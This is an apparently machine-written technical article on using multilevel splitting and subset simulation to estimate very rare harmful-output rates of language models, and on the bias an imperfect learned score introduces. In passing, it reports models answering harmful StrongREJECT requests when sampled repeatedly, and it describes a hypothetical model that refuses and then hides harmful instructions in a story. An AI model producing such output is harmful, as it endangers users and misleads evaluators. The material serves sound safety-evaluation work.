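# Multilevel splitting for estimating the probability of rare harmful AI outputs, and the bias from an imperfect score function

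## Why very small failure rates are hard to measure

Multilevel splitting is a family of methods for estimating the probability of an event so rare that ordinary sampling almost never produces it. The methods divide a random process's path to the event into stages, estimate the probability of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiply these probabilities. Structural engineers use one form, subset simulation, to estimate how likely a building or bridge is to fail. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar problem. A well-trained model may write something harmful only once in a million answers, and its developer needs to know whether the true rate is nearer one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

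Splitting needs a score that rises as the process nears failure. Engineers can usually get this score from the physics of the system, but for text it generally has to come from another trained model, whose scores can be wrong.

### Two different probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A single fixed prompt therefore has some probability of producing a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the probability that a judge labels the model's output harmful. A judge is an automated classifier or language model that reads a finished output and decides whether it is harmful. The paper's judge gives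 each answer one of five grades from 0 to 1, and a grade of 0.75 or higher counts as harmful.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead studies the probability that a prompt drawn at random from a specified population, called the prompt distribution, leads to a given output. The model always picks the most probable token, so only the choice of prompt is random. In real use, both the prompt and the model's sampling are random, and the overall failure rate is the average failure probability across prompts, with each prompt weighted by how often users send it.

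An average failure rate of one in a million can describe very different models. Every prompt might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, in which case a malicious user would need about a million attempts. Or one prompt in a million might produce harm every time and the rest never, in which case anyone who found that prompt could reliably get harmful output. An estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about similar prompts, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

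Testing a model with one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that it sometimes answers harmfully. In the first experiment, five small open-weight models received 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get round the models' training. When each model gave one "greedy" answer, built from the most probable token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small numbers of samples but less safe beyond about a thousand.

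These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. With 10,000 answers per prompt, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 63% of safe prompts. The experiment is good evidence that many refusals are only probable, but weaker evidence about how many.

### The cost of direct sampling

The obvious way to estimate a probability is direct sampling: draw n ordinary outputs, count the harmful ones, and divide by n. Call the true probability p. The count has an average of np and a standard deviation (its typical distance from that average) of √(np(1 − p)). For small p this is almost exactly √(np). Dividing the one by the other gives the relative error of the estimate:

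relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

The relative error therefore depends on the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample, not the total number drawn. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful outputs, which means drawing about 100 million outputs if p is one in a million. Halving the error requires four times as many draws, and a failure ten times rarer requires ten times as many for the same error.

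Most evaluations are far smaller than that and find no harmful outputs. The chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The strongest claim that n clean outputs support at 95% confidence is therefore that p is below about 3/n. Ten thousand clean outputs give a bound of about 3 in 10,000, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. As Wu and Hilton note, when p is well under 1/n, direct sampling returns zero almost every time, whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

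In their own study, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs through each model to get reference values for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. This was feasible because the models had at most four layers and the event was a single output token. Even so, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would turn up only about four times in such a run, which by the formula above leaves a relative error of nearly 50%.

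The error of an estimate has two parts. Bias is the difference between the average estimate over many runs and the true value, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. Direct sampling has no bias with respect to the event it counts, but for rare events its variance is too high for it to be useful. If the failure rate is one in a million and each run samples 100,000 outputs, about nine runs in ten find no harmful outputs and report a rate of zero. Nearly all the others find one and report a rate of one in 100,000, which is ten times too high. The average over many runs approaches the true rate, even though no single run gives an estimate close to it. More samples reduce variance, and repeated runs reveal it. Bias can be harder to detect because a biased method can give the same wrong answer every time, and the agreement between runs can be mistaken for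 accuracy.

### Why one in a million is not small enough to ignore

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The daily count is probably well above that now, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports 1.2 billion active users. At the 2025 volume, a failure rate of one in a million messages would mean 2,500 harmful answers a day. An evaluation that sampled 10,000 outputs from this traffic and found none harmful could not rule out 750,000 harmful answers a day. To show by direct sampling that the expected number is below one a day, a tester would need about 7.5 billion outputs with no failures, which is three days of all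 ChatGPT traffic at the 2025 volume.

Angell and colleagues make the same point with smaller numbers: at a million queries a day and a risk of one in a million for each, a model will produce one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, since some days bring two or three and others none.)

How much a very small failure rate matters depends on the harm. A rude answer once in a million messages is a nuisance. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* covers behaviour so damaging that even one occurrence would be unacceptable. A deployed model handles far more inputs than it saw in training, so training alone may not make such behaviour rare enough. Another reason the post gives for measuring tiny rates is that conditions can change between training and use, sometimes because an attacker changes them,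 and an input that was very rare in testing may then become common.

### One in a million as six steps

A probability of one in a million is hard to measure, but a probability of one in ten is easy, and the first is the product of six of the second. Suppose that every output that ends in the rare event must first pass through five broader events, each containing the next, so that the rare event itself is the sixth. Suppose also that one output in ten reaches the first event, and that at each later stage one in ten of those that got so far goes on to the next. Then

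p = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

The first factor is an ordinary probability. Each of the other five is the conditional probability that an output reaches an event, given that it has reached the previous one.

With N independent samples, the estimate of a one-in-ten probability has a relative variance (the square of the relative error) of 0.9/(0.1 × N), or 9/N. When the stages are independent, the relative variances of the six factors approximately add up, to 54/N. An overall error of 10% is a relative variance of 0.01, which requires N = 5,400 at each stage, or 32,400 samples in all, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

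This calculation overstates the method's advantage, because it assumes that independent samples that have already reached each stage are available without any work to generate them. Actual algorithms have to generate them, typically by copying the samples that got through and letting each copy develop differently, and the copies resemble one another. The Alignment Research Center post mentions splitting as a method that could carry over to language models, but notes that it still has to find actual examples of the rare event. If no sample reaches the last stage, the product of the stage probabilities is zero. The next section explains how the algorithms generate their samples and what mathematicians have proved about the result.

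Importance sampling, like splitting, can reduce the number of samples needed. It draws from a changed distribution in which the rare event is common, such as a version of the model deliberately made less safe. It then weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the changed one, so the weighted average still estimates the original probability. Splitting leaves the model as it is and changes only how many copies of each sample continue to the next level.

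### From a beam to a paragraph

A score function usually defines the broader, intermediate events needed for the six steps. It gives each sample, finished or unfinished, a number meant to rise as the sample gets closer to the rare event. A threshold on that number is called a level, and the samples above it form one intermediate event. Five increasing levels, followed by the rare event itself, give the six steps.

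Choosing a score function is easy for a steel beam. In the simplest account, the beam fails when the stress at some point exceeds the steel's limit. An engineer who knows the load and the dimensions can compute the largest stress from a formula and set the levels at, say, 50%, 60% and 70% of the limit. Because the same quantity defines failure and measures the distance to it, a simulated load that brings the stress to 90% of the limit is closer to breaking the beam than one that brings it to 40%.

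Engineers can compute the stress in a structure to judge how close it is to failing, but no comparable quantity exists for an unfinished text. When a model is asked for instructions to build a weapon, an answer that opens with a refusal will usually end as one, but a few such answers go on to give the instructions as part of a story. An answer full of the vocabulary of explosives may turn out to be a harmless account of mining. The natural measure of closeness to harm is the probability that the unfinished text will end in harm, but knowing that probability for every beginning would already solve the original problem. In practice, a developer trains a model to estimate it or borrows a classifier built for another purpose. Either way, the score is learned from examples, so it will be least reliable near the rare event, where examples are scarce.

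Researchers often also use a learned model to classify the finished text as harmful or not. The Alignment Research Center post, for example, defines "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, gives a reply ending in "yes". This makes a vague event exact, but the definition now depends on GPT-4's verdict, which may be mistaken.

Two numbers describe how well a judge's labels match the truth. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and that a judge flags 12, of which 8 are among those 10. Its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. Its labels give a failure rate of 1.2%, but the true rate is 1%. More samples would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong figure. The estimate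 can be unbiased for the rate at which the judge flags outputs and still be biased for the rate at which the model produces harmful ones.

Errors in a score that only steers the sampling do not necessarily do the same damage as errors in the judge. Depending on how the algorithm uses the score, they may send copies to the wrong places, which wastes samples and raises the variance but leaves the average correct, or they may bias the estimate. An engineer can check the stress formula for a beam against the laws of mechanics, but there are no comparable laws for checking a score for harmful text, and the events that would test it are too rare to collect. It is therefore an open question whether an estimate built up in stages can be trusted when the score that defines the stages is learned.

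## How estimation in stages works and what is proved about it

Multilevel splitting began in nuclear physics. In 1951 Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published a way to estimate how many particles get through a barrier when almost all the simulated ones stop inside it. Whenever a simulated particle got far enough, they split it into several copies, divided its weight among them, and simulated each copy separately. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace a similar idea from the same decade to simulations of polymer molecules.

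Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano applied splitting to telecommunications in 1991. Their method, RESTART, restarts a simulated network several times from each moment when, for example, a queue grows past a threshold. This requires a process that unfolds in time, so it doesn't work for a problem like a random load on a beam. In 2001 the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation, which handles such cases by moving whole samples with a Markov chain. Cérou and Guyader's adaptive multilevel splitting, from 2007, chooses its levels during the run. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) treats subset simulation, adaptive multilevel splitting and nested sampling, a method from Bayesian statistics, as one adaptive technique developed under different names.

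### The algorithm

Call the intermediate events A₁, A₂ and so on, up to Aₘ, which is the rare event itself. Each contains the next, so the conditional probability P(Aₖ | Aₖ₋₁) is simply P(Aₖ)/P(Aₖ₋₁). Multiplying these ratios together cancels everything except the last probability:

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₘ | Aₘ₋₁)

This identity is exact. The work lies in estimating the factors, which takes samples from the original distribution restricted to each event in turn. The common adaptive form of the algorithm gets them as follows:

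1. Draw N independent samples, or particles, from the original distribution and compute the score of each.
2. Set the next level at a quantile of the scores, so that a chosen fraction p₀ of the samples lies above it. If this level would pass the threshold of the rare event, go to step 5.
3. Discard the samples below the level and refill the set to N by copying randomly chosen survivors.
4. Refresh the copies, so that they differ from one another but still follow the original distribution restricted to the region above the level. Compute the new scores and return to step 2.
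5. Find the fraction of the current samples that lies in the rare event, and multiply it by p₀ once for every level passed.

If p₀ is 0.1 and 130 of 1,000 samples lie in the rare event after five levels, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.13, or 1.3 in a million. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as the standard choice in subset simulation. Cérou and Guyader suggest 3/4, which takes 48 levels to reach a probability of one in a million.

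An analyst can also fix the levels in advance and multiply the fractions of samples that pass each one. If a level is badly placed, no sample may pass it, and the fixed-level algorithm in *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation* (2016) then gives an estimate of zero. Quantile levels avoid this, because some samples always lie above the quantile unless their scores tie. But if the event is impossible, quantile levels keep approaching the threshold without reaching it, and the run never ends. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues stop the run and report zero once the running product drops below a chosen minimum, since the product can only fall.

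### Moving whole samples with a Markov chain

After step 3 the set contains exact duplicates, which add no information until something changes them. Subset simulation changes them with a Markov chain, a series of random moves in which each move depends only on the current position. The usual recipe is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Write f(x) for the probability density of x under the original distribution and S(x) for its score. For a sample x above the level L, one step goes like this:

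1. Propose a new sample x′ from a distribution q(x′ | x), for example by adding a small random change to x.
2. Compute the acceptance probability a = min{1, f(x′) q(x | x′) / [f(x) q(x′ | x)]}.
3. Draw a random number to accept x′ with probability a. If the draw rejects x′, or if S(x′) is below L, stay at x.

Suppose the samples come from a standard normal distribution, the score is the value itself, the level is 2.9 and the current sample is 3.0. The proposal adds a random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the two q terms cancel. A proposed move to 3.2 has a density ratio of e^(−0.62), so the chain accepts it with probability 54%. A proposed move to 2.8 would always pass the density test, because 2.8 has a higher density than 3.0, but it lies below the level, so the chain stays at 3.0.

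The formula for a makes the flow of probability from x to x′ equal to the flow from x′ to x. Samples that follow the restricted distribution therefore still follow it after any number of steps. The formula uses only the ratio of two densities, so it doesn't require the unknown probability of being above the level. Webb and colleagues apply a fixed number of steps to each copy separately, and note that more steps make the samples less alike.

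A finished text can move in the same way. One simple proposal picks a position at random, independently of the text, keeps everything before it and has the model generate the rest again. The densities in the acceptance ratio then cancel, so a equals 1 and the move succeeds whenever the new text scores above the level. Near the rare event, however, most new texts will probably score below the level and leave the sample unchanged.

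### Continuing unfinished samples

Since a language model writes one token at a time, the algorithm can also copy the first part of a text and let the model continue from there. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) sets out this method for any process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Generated text is such a process if the state is the whole text so far, including the prompt.

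Suppose a score function rates the text after every token, and four answers to a prompt have highest scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The algorithm discards the two lowest, which sets the level at 0.2. To replace each one, it picks one of the two survivors at random and copies its text through the first token where the score exceeds 0.2. The model then writes the rest with fresh randomness. All four answers now have a highest score above 0.2, and the running estimate is 2/4.

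This method needs no proposal distribution or rejection step because the model generates the new text with the right probabilities. It also takes less computation than writing a new answer. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) measures the computation for a level by the number of simulation steps that the particles take from there. By that measure, a copy that branches off at token 200 of a 500-token answer requires generating only 300 tokens. However, copies share their opening, so if a survivor's first 200 tokens are unlikely to lead to a harmful output, the same is true of every copy.

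A copy and its parent tie, meaning they have the same highest score, when neither ever scores higher than at the point where they separated. The algorithm must then discard every answer at or below the level, even if that is more than planned, and multiply the estimate by the fraction that remains. If all the answers tie, none remains and the estimate is zero. Ties are uncommon in continuous problems, though Bréhier and colleagues did encounter them over many iterations and runs. A score with only five possible values, like the grades from Angell and colleagues' judge, would produce ties at every level.

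### How the levels affect the variance

With fixed levels and independent samples at every stage, the error is easy to work out. Let pₖ be the true conditional probability at stage k. The estimate of pₖ from N samples has relative variance (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ), and for a product of independent estimates

relative variance = [1 + (1 − p₁)/(N p₁)] × … × [1 + (1 − pₘ)/(N pₘ)] − 1

When N is large, this is close to the sum of the terms (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ). For a given number of levels and a given overall probability, the sum is smallest when all the pₖ are equal. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give 54/N. If one stage instead has a probability of one in a thousand, and the other five have equal probabilities that keep the overall probability at one in a million, the sum is about 1,014/N, of which 999/N comes from the one hard stage. An analyst who sets levels in advance, with little idea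 of how the scores are distributed, can easily create a stage like this. Quantile levels prevent it.

Cérou and Guyader proved that, as N grows, the relative variance of the adaptive estimate approaches that of a fixed-level run with the best possible levels. The only extra work is sorting the scores. Their proof assumes that the score has a continuous density around each level, which is true of the stress in a beam but not of a score that takes a limited set of values.

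Adding levels lowers the variance. Using 48 levels with p₀ = 3/4 gives about 16/N, compared with 54/N for six levels with p₀ = 1/10. As the number of levels grows and each becomes easier to pass, the sum falls towards (−log p)/N, where log is the natural logarithm. This limit is 13.8/N when p is one in a million.

### Replacing one particle at a time

The algorithm reaches this limit if it discards only the lowest-scoring particle at each step. That particle's score becomes the new level, a new particle replaces it, and the algorithm multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N. If it makes J replacements before every particle is in the rare event, the final estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ.

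Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, derived the exact behaviour of this estimate, assuming that each replacement is an independent draw from the distribution above the level. They replace each score s with a height h = −log P(S > s), where P(S > s) is the probability that a new sample scores higher than s. This preserves the order of the samples, so the algorithm makes the same choices. For any score with a continuous distribution, the heights of independent samples follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The rare event, which has probability p, begins at height −log p.

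The lowest of N such heights is also exponential, with mean 1/N. Exponential variables are memoryless, meaning that if one exceeds some value, the excess has the same distribution as the original variable. So after the algorithm replaces the lowest particle, the N heights measured from the new level are again independent exponentials with mean 1. The level therefore rises in independent exponential steps with mean 1/N, and J, the number of steps that fit below the height −log p, has a Poisson distribution with mean −N log p.

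The mean and variance of the estimate follow from a standard formula. If J is Poisson with mean λ, the average of zᴶ is e^(λ(z − 1)). Setting z = 1 − 1/N and λ = −N log p gives

average estimate = e^(−λ/N) = e^(log p) = p

The estimate is exactly right on average, even with a handful of particles. Setting z = (1 − 1/N)² gives the average of the squared estimate, and from it

relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ (−log p)/N

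With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, a run needs 13,816 replacements on average, with a standard deviation of 118, and the estimate has a relative error of 11.8%. About 95% of runs give an estimate between 0.79 and 1.25 in a million. Direct sampling would need about 72 million samples for the same error, while this method needs roughly 14,800, including the first thousand.

The advantage of splitting over direct sampling grows as the event gets rarer. For a relative error of 10%, the formula in the 2014 analysis gives about 20,500 draws when the event's probability is one in a million and 45,000 when it is one in a billion. Direct sampling needs 100 million and 100 billion draws, respectively.

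These figures count each replacement as one draw, which understates the computation required. If each replacement takes 20 Metropolis steps, it needs 20 new scores, and the run above needs about 277,000 scores in total. This is still about 260 times fewer than direct sampling needs. The advantage disappears at about 5,200 steps per replacement, or at fewer steps if the replacements are not close to independent.

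In this idealised analysis, replacing one particle at a time is the best choice for both variance and computation. But it is slow on hardware built to generate hundreds of answers at once, because each replacement must wait for the one before. One solution is to run many independent copies of the algorithm in parallel and average their estimates. The average is unbiased because each estimate is unbiased.

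### When the average estimate is exact

In practice, replacements are not independent draws, so unbiasedness needs a different argument, given here for levels fixed in advance. If s of the N samples pass a level, each survivor gets N/s copies on average, and the running estimate is multiplied by s/N. These factors cancel, so copying does not change a survivor's average contribution to the final estimate. Since this holds at every level, the average estimate is p. Copies of the same parent resemble one another, but this affects only the variance.

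*Particle filters* (2013) reaches the same conclusion by showing that fixed-level splitting of a random process is a special case of the particle filter, an algorithm for tracking a hidden process that gives unbiased estimates of this kind of probability. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* describes its fixed-level estimate as unbiased for ideal independent samples, but the argument doesn't need this condition. It also covers whole samples moved by Metropolis steps, because those steps preserve the distribution above the level, so the estimate is correct on average even if the chain barely moves.

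This argument does not hold for adaptive levels, because the same samples are used both to set a level and to count how many reach it. Earlier proofs for the adaptive case assumed that replacement samples are independent. For a process in several dimensions, this means using the ideal score, which is the exact probability that an unfinished sample will end in the rare event and is unknown in practice.

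The 2015 theorem of Bréhier and colleagues removes the assumption for unfinished processes. The average estimate equals p for any score function, any number of particles and any minimum number replaced per step. The theorem's conditions include these details of the procedure described above: each copy branches off at the first state whose score is strictly above the level, it continues with fresh randomness from the process itself, and the algorithm discards all ties. The last factor must be the fraction of particles that end in the rare event, not the fraction with a high score. The theorem does not require the process to be continuous, so it applies to text.

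Analysts can use this result to check their estimates by running the algorithm with two different score functions. The two averages should agree once there are enough runs. In some of Bréhier and colleagues' experiments, the confidence intervals from different scores did not overlap when there were too few runs. The theorem guarantees that the average over infinitely many runs is correct, but it does not limit the variance, which depends heavily on the choice of score.

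### The upward bias of quantile levels

Engineers usually run subset simulation with whole samples, quantile levels and a fixed factor p₀ per level. Run this way, the method has a bias of order 1/N, normally upward, so it slightly overstates the failure probability. The bias arises even when the samples are independent.

Suppose the algorithm keeps the best 100 of 1,000 samples and multiplies by 0.1. The level it sets depends on the samples, so the true probability c of exceeding that level is not exactly 0.1. If p is the probability of the rare event, the remaining stages estimate p/c, and the overall estimate is on average p times the mean of 0.1/c. A level that is too high raises 0.1/c above 1 by more than an equally misplaced low level reduces it below 1, so the errors do not cancel.

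The exact size of the bias depends on where the level lies in the gap between the discarded and the kept samples. If the level is the lowest kept score, the mean of 0.1/c is 100/99, a bias of about 1% per level, or 5% after five levels. If it is the highest discarded score, the mean is exactly 1 and there is no bias. Bréhier and colleagues proved in 2014 that the idealised estimate is unbiased with this second convention, however many particles the algorithm replaces at a time.

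If c averages exactly p₀, the bias per level is about (1 − p₀)/(N p₀), the same expression as the relative variance per level. The total relative bias is then roughly the square of the relative error. Six stages of 1,000 samples give a 23% error and therefore a bias of about 5%, while a run with a 5% error has a bias of about 0.25%. The bias is small compared with the noise in a single run, but it matters when averaging hundreds of small runs, because averaging reduces only the noise. The remedy is to use one adaptive run to choose the levels, then fix them and estimate the probability with new samples.

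An upward bias also weakens guarantees that depend on there being none. Wang and colleagues bound how far their running estimate can overshoot, assuming that each level's estimate does not on average exceed the true conditional probability. They say this assumption allows for the order-1/N bias, and report that the assumption held in their experiments. A downward bias would satisfy it, but the upward bias of ordinary quantile levels violates it, if only slightly when N is large.

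### Why the chain has to mix

A Markov chain mixes well if its position after a reasonable number of steps depends little on where it started. With quantile levels, poor mixing can cause bias. According to the 2014 analysis, Metropolis steps introduce both bias and correlation between particles, and both vanish only as the number of steps goes to infinity. Cérou and Guyader proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of particles grows, but we can infer little from this about the accuracy of a run with a few hundred particles.

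With fixed levels, poor mixing adds variance but no bias. Cérou and Guyader's formula for the relative variance has two parts. One is the sum over levels given above, which no choice of chain can reduce. The other measures how much the samples that have just passed a level differ in their chances of reaching the rare event, and it is zero if every refreshed copy is independent of its parent. Suppose p₀ is 0.1, the chain hardly moves, and half of the survivors at some level have no chance of going further while the other half have twice the average chance. This adds about 10/N to the relative variance, slightly more than an extra level would.

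Splitting does worst when the rare event consists of separate regions. For example, a model might produce harmful text either as a story or as computer code, with nothing in between that scores above the level. A chain that changes a few words at a time cannot get from one to the other, because it rejects every move that falls below the level. If no story survives the early levels, no later step can bring one back, and the estimate includes only the harmful code. Adding Metropolis steps of the same size does not help, but using more particles or larger moves does.

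### The rare event must lie inside every level

The product identity holds only if each event contains the next, so every outcome in the rare event must score above every level. If a fifth of harmful outputs score below the last level, subset simulation with whole samples estimates the probability of only the other four-fifths, so its estimate is 20% too low however many samples it uses. Bréhier and colleagues' theorem has a weaker requirement, that there is some top level that every path exceeds by the time it enters the rare event.

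When a separate test decides what counts as harmful, an analyst can satisfy the weaker form by giving any finished output that the test labels harmful a score higher than every other possible score, whatever score its unfinished text had. The algorithm then counts a harmful answer that looked harmless until its last sentence, because the answer's score passes all the remaining levels at once. Subset simulation can use the same rule on finished texts, but its intermediate levels do not make samples that jump from a low score to the top more common.

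## What an imperfect score does to the estimate

A learned score can be used in three ways in a splitting run. It can determine which unfinished answers get more continuations. It can define the rare event, if the analyst counts every output above a final threshold as a failure. It can also be used to label finished outputs. An error in the score that only adds noise in the first use can, in the other two, bias the estimate in a way that more sampling doesn't fix.

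Suppose a model can respond harmfully to a prompt in two ways. With probability 10⁻⁶ it openly gives harmful instructions. With probability 9 × 10⁻⁶ it begins with a refusal and then works the same instructions into a story. The true probability of harm is therefore 10⁻⁵. The score comes from a classifier trained on examples of open compliance, so it rises when the model complies openly but stays low when the model puts the instructions in a story.

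### Why errors in guiding leave the average correct

Dividing a particle's weight among its copies makes the estimate correct on average for any score function. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, by Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, quotes this rule from Kahn and Harris.

Let h(x) be the probability that an unfinished answer x ends in harm when the model continues it normally. Start N particles with weight 1/N each, and follow the total

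Z = w₁h(x₁) + w₂h(x₂) + … + w_N h(x_N)

1. Before the model has written anything, h equals p for every particle and the weights add up to 1, so Z = p.
2. As the model writes more tokens, h rises for some particles and falls for others. Its average stays the same, because the chance of harm from x is the average of the chances from all the ways in which x can continue.
3. When the algorithm replaces a particle of weight w with c copies of weight w/c, Z does not change. The algorithm may also thin out particles at random, keeping each with probability 1/r and multiplying the survivors' weights by r. This leaves Z unchanged on average.
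4. At the end, a separate test labels every answer. Now h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, so Z is the total weight of the harmful answers, which is the estimate.

The average estimate is therefore p. The score affects only the numbers c and r, and both cancel.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for generated text. The algorithm pauses at set points and sorts the unfinished answers into bins. It then draws a chosen number of copies from each bin, picking parents in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies. Every occupied bin must keep at least one copy. The analyst can change the sorting rule during a run, as long as the rule uses only what the model has written so far.

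That last condition means we can't save computation by stopping any answer that looks unpromising and counting it as harmless. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) discusses the equivalent shortcut for simulated processes, which is to end a path once it has fallen well below the level it had reached. This biases the estimate because a few of those paths would have recovered. The paper's remedy is the random thinning in step 3, which physicists call Russian roulette.

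Adaptive multilevel splitting also discards the lowest-scoring answers, but only after the model has finished every answer. If every harmful answer gets the top score, as the previous section recommended, the algorithm discards only answers that have already tested as harmless.

### The two routes under two algorithms

Suppose one algorithm stops every answer whose score is low at the halfway point. It stops all the stories, so it can find only open compliance. Its estimate converges to 10⁻⁶, which is 90% too low, and taking more samples won't remove this error.

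A second algorithm shares weights correctly and keeps 1,000 particles in the low-score region. Almost all of the model's answers fall in this region, so each particle there carries a weight of about 0.001. We can assume that particles at higher levels accurately estimate the probability of open compliance. Each low-scoring particle has a 9 × 10⁻⁶ chance of becoming a harmful story, so the chance that a run contains one is about 1,000 × 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.9%. If it does, that story adds 0.001 to the estimate.

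About 99.1% of runs therefore give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, and the other 0.9% give one near 10⁻³. The average is

10⁻⁶ + 0.009 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵

which is exactly right. Yet no single run comes close to it. Nearly all are ten times too low, and the rest are a hundred times too high.

### Apparent bias

Unbiased estimators of rare events usually come out too low, and occasional huge overestimates bring their average up to the true value. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) describes this pattern, called apparent bias, as a well-known feature of such estimators.

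Independent runs can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the two-route example, there is a 91% chance that ten runs all give about 10⁻⁶ because none of them finds a harmful story. A confidence interval computed from their scatter would then be narrow and centered on the wrong value. It takes about 333 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful story. Importance sampling has a similar weakness. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that a badly chosen sampling distribution can make an estimate unstable, and that the data may not show this until the analyst has generated a massive number of samples.

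Some common ways of summarising the results underestimate the probability. In the example, the median of any large set of runs is about 10⁻⁶, and so is the mean if an analyst removes the 10⁻³ results as outliers. Averaging the logarithms, which seems natural for quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, gives 1.06 × 10⁻⁶. Only the plain mean converges to the true value, but slowly. Reducing its relative error to 10% takes about 9,000 runs, with 9 million particles in the low-score region. Direct sampling would need a similar number, 10 million answers, because splitting amounts to direct sampling on the route where the score stays low.

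Bréhier and colleagues measured the same effect in a physical model. A particle moves at random in a landscape with two deep valleys, joined by an upper and a lower channel. The rare event is reaching the far valley before returning to the near one. They ran adaptive multilevel splitting two million times with each of two scores, using 100 particles per run.

When the score was the distance from the bottom of the near valley, the successful runs split about evenly between the channels, and the average estimate was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. When the score was the horizontal position, 98% of successful runs used only the lower channel, and their average estimate was 0.55 × 10⁻⁹, about a third of the average with the distance score. Only 0.08% used the upper channel alone, but their average was 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 4,000 times as high as that of the lower-channel runs. They accounted for about three-quarters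 of the overall average of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. Even after two million runs, the 95% confidence interval for the upper channel's contribution was about 0.2 to 3.7 × 10⁻⁹.

The share of runs that returned zero was a misleading guide to a score's quality here. The distance score was much more reliable than horizontal position, even though more of its runs found no successful path and so returned zero (19%, compared with 1%).

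Bréhier and colleagues also tested four scores on a landscape in which one parameter controls whether one or two paths connect the valleys. All four gave similar scatter when there was a single path, but with two paths, the estimates based on horizontal position scattered far more than the others. This suggests that the extra scatter came from a score that favoured one path over the other, and not simply from the small probability, and there are probably many more than two routes to harmful text.

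One warning sign, visible within a single run, is that the final particles descend from only a few of the original ones. The estimate then depends on a handful of early random choices, however many particles the run ends with. Bréhier and colleagues show a case in which all 20 final particles descended from just two of the original ones.

### The ideal score

The function h in the proof is the ideal score. Physicists call it the committor, and Liu and colleagues call it the prefix value function. It reduces the variance because it groups answers that have the same chance of ending in harm.

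In Liu and colleagues' algorithm, variance has two sources. One is the model's own randomness as it continues each answer. The other is the random choice of which answers to copy, and a bin's contribution to it is

W² × V / n

where W is the bin's total weight, n is the number of copies drawn from it, and V is the variance of h among the answers in it. If all of them have the same h, then V is zero and it makes no difference which ones the algorithm copies. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give the corresponding rule for levels: the chance of reaching the next level should be the same from every state in which the process can enter the current one. Levels of the ideal score satisfy this rule as long as the process cannot jump over part of a level. Text can jump, since one word may change the prospects of an answer completely, so even the ideal score is only approximately optimal.

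In the simple models studied in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), the ideal score kept the variance close to its theoretical minimum, while other scores could give higher variance. Even with the ideal score, estimates still appear biased if there are too few particles. For example, with ten particles, independent replacements and a true probability of one in a million, about half of all runs give less than half the true value.

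In the two-route example, suppose that nine in 1,000 low-scoring answers turn into stories and that one in 1,000 of those stories ends in harm. The ideal score rises as soon as a story begins. A run with 1,000 low-scoring particles contains about nine stories. If the algorithm makes 1,000 copies of each story, with a weight of one in a million per copy, about nine copies end in harm. This reduces the relative error for this route in a single run from more than 1,000% to 47%, but requires about 9,000 extra continuations.

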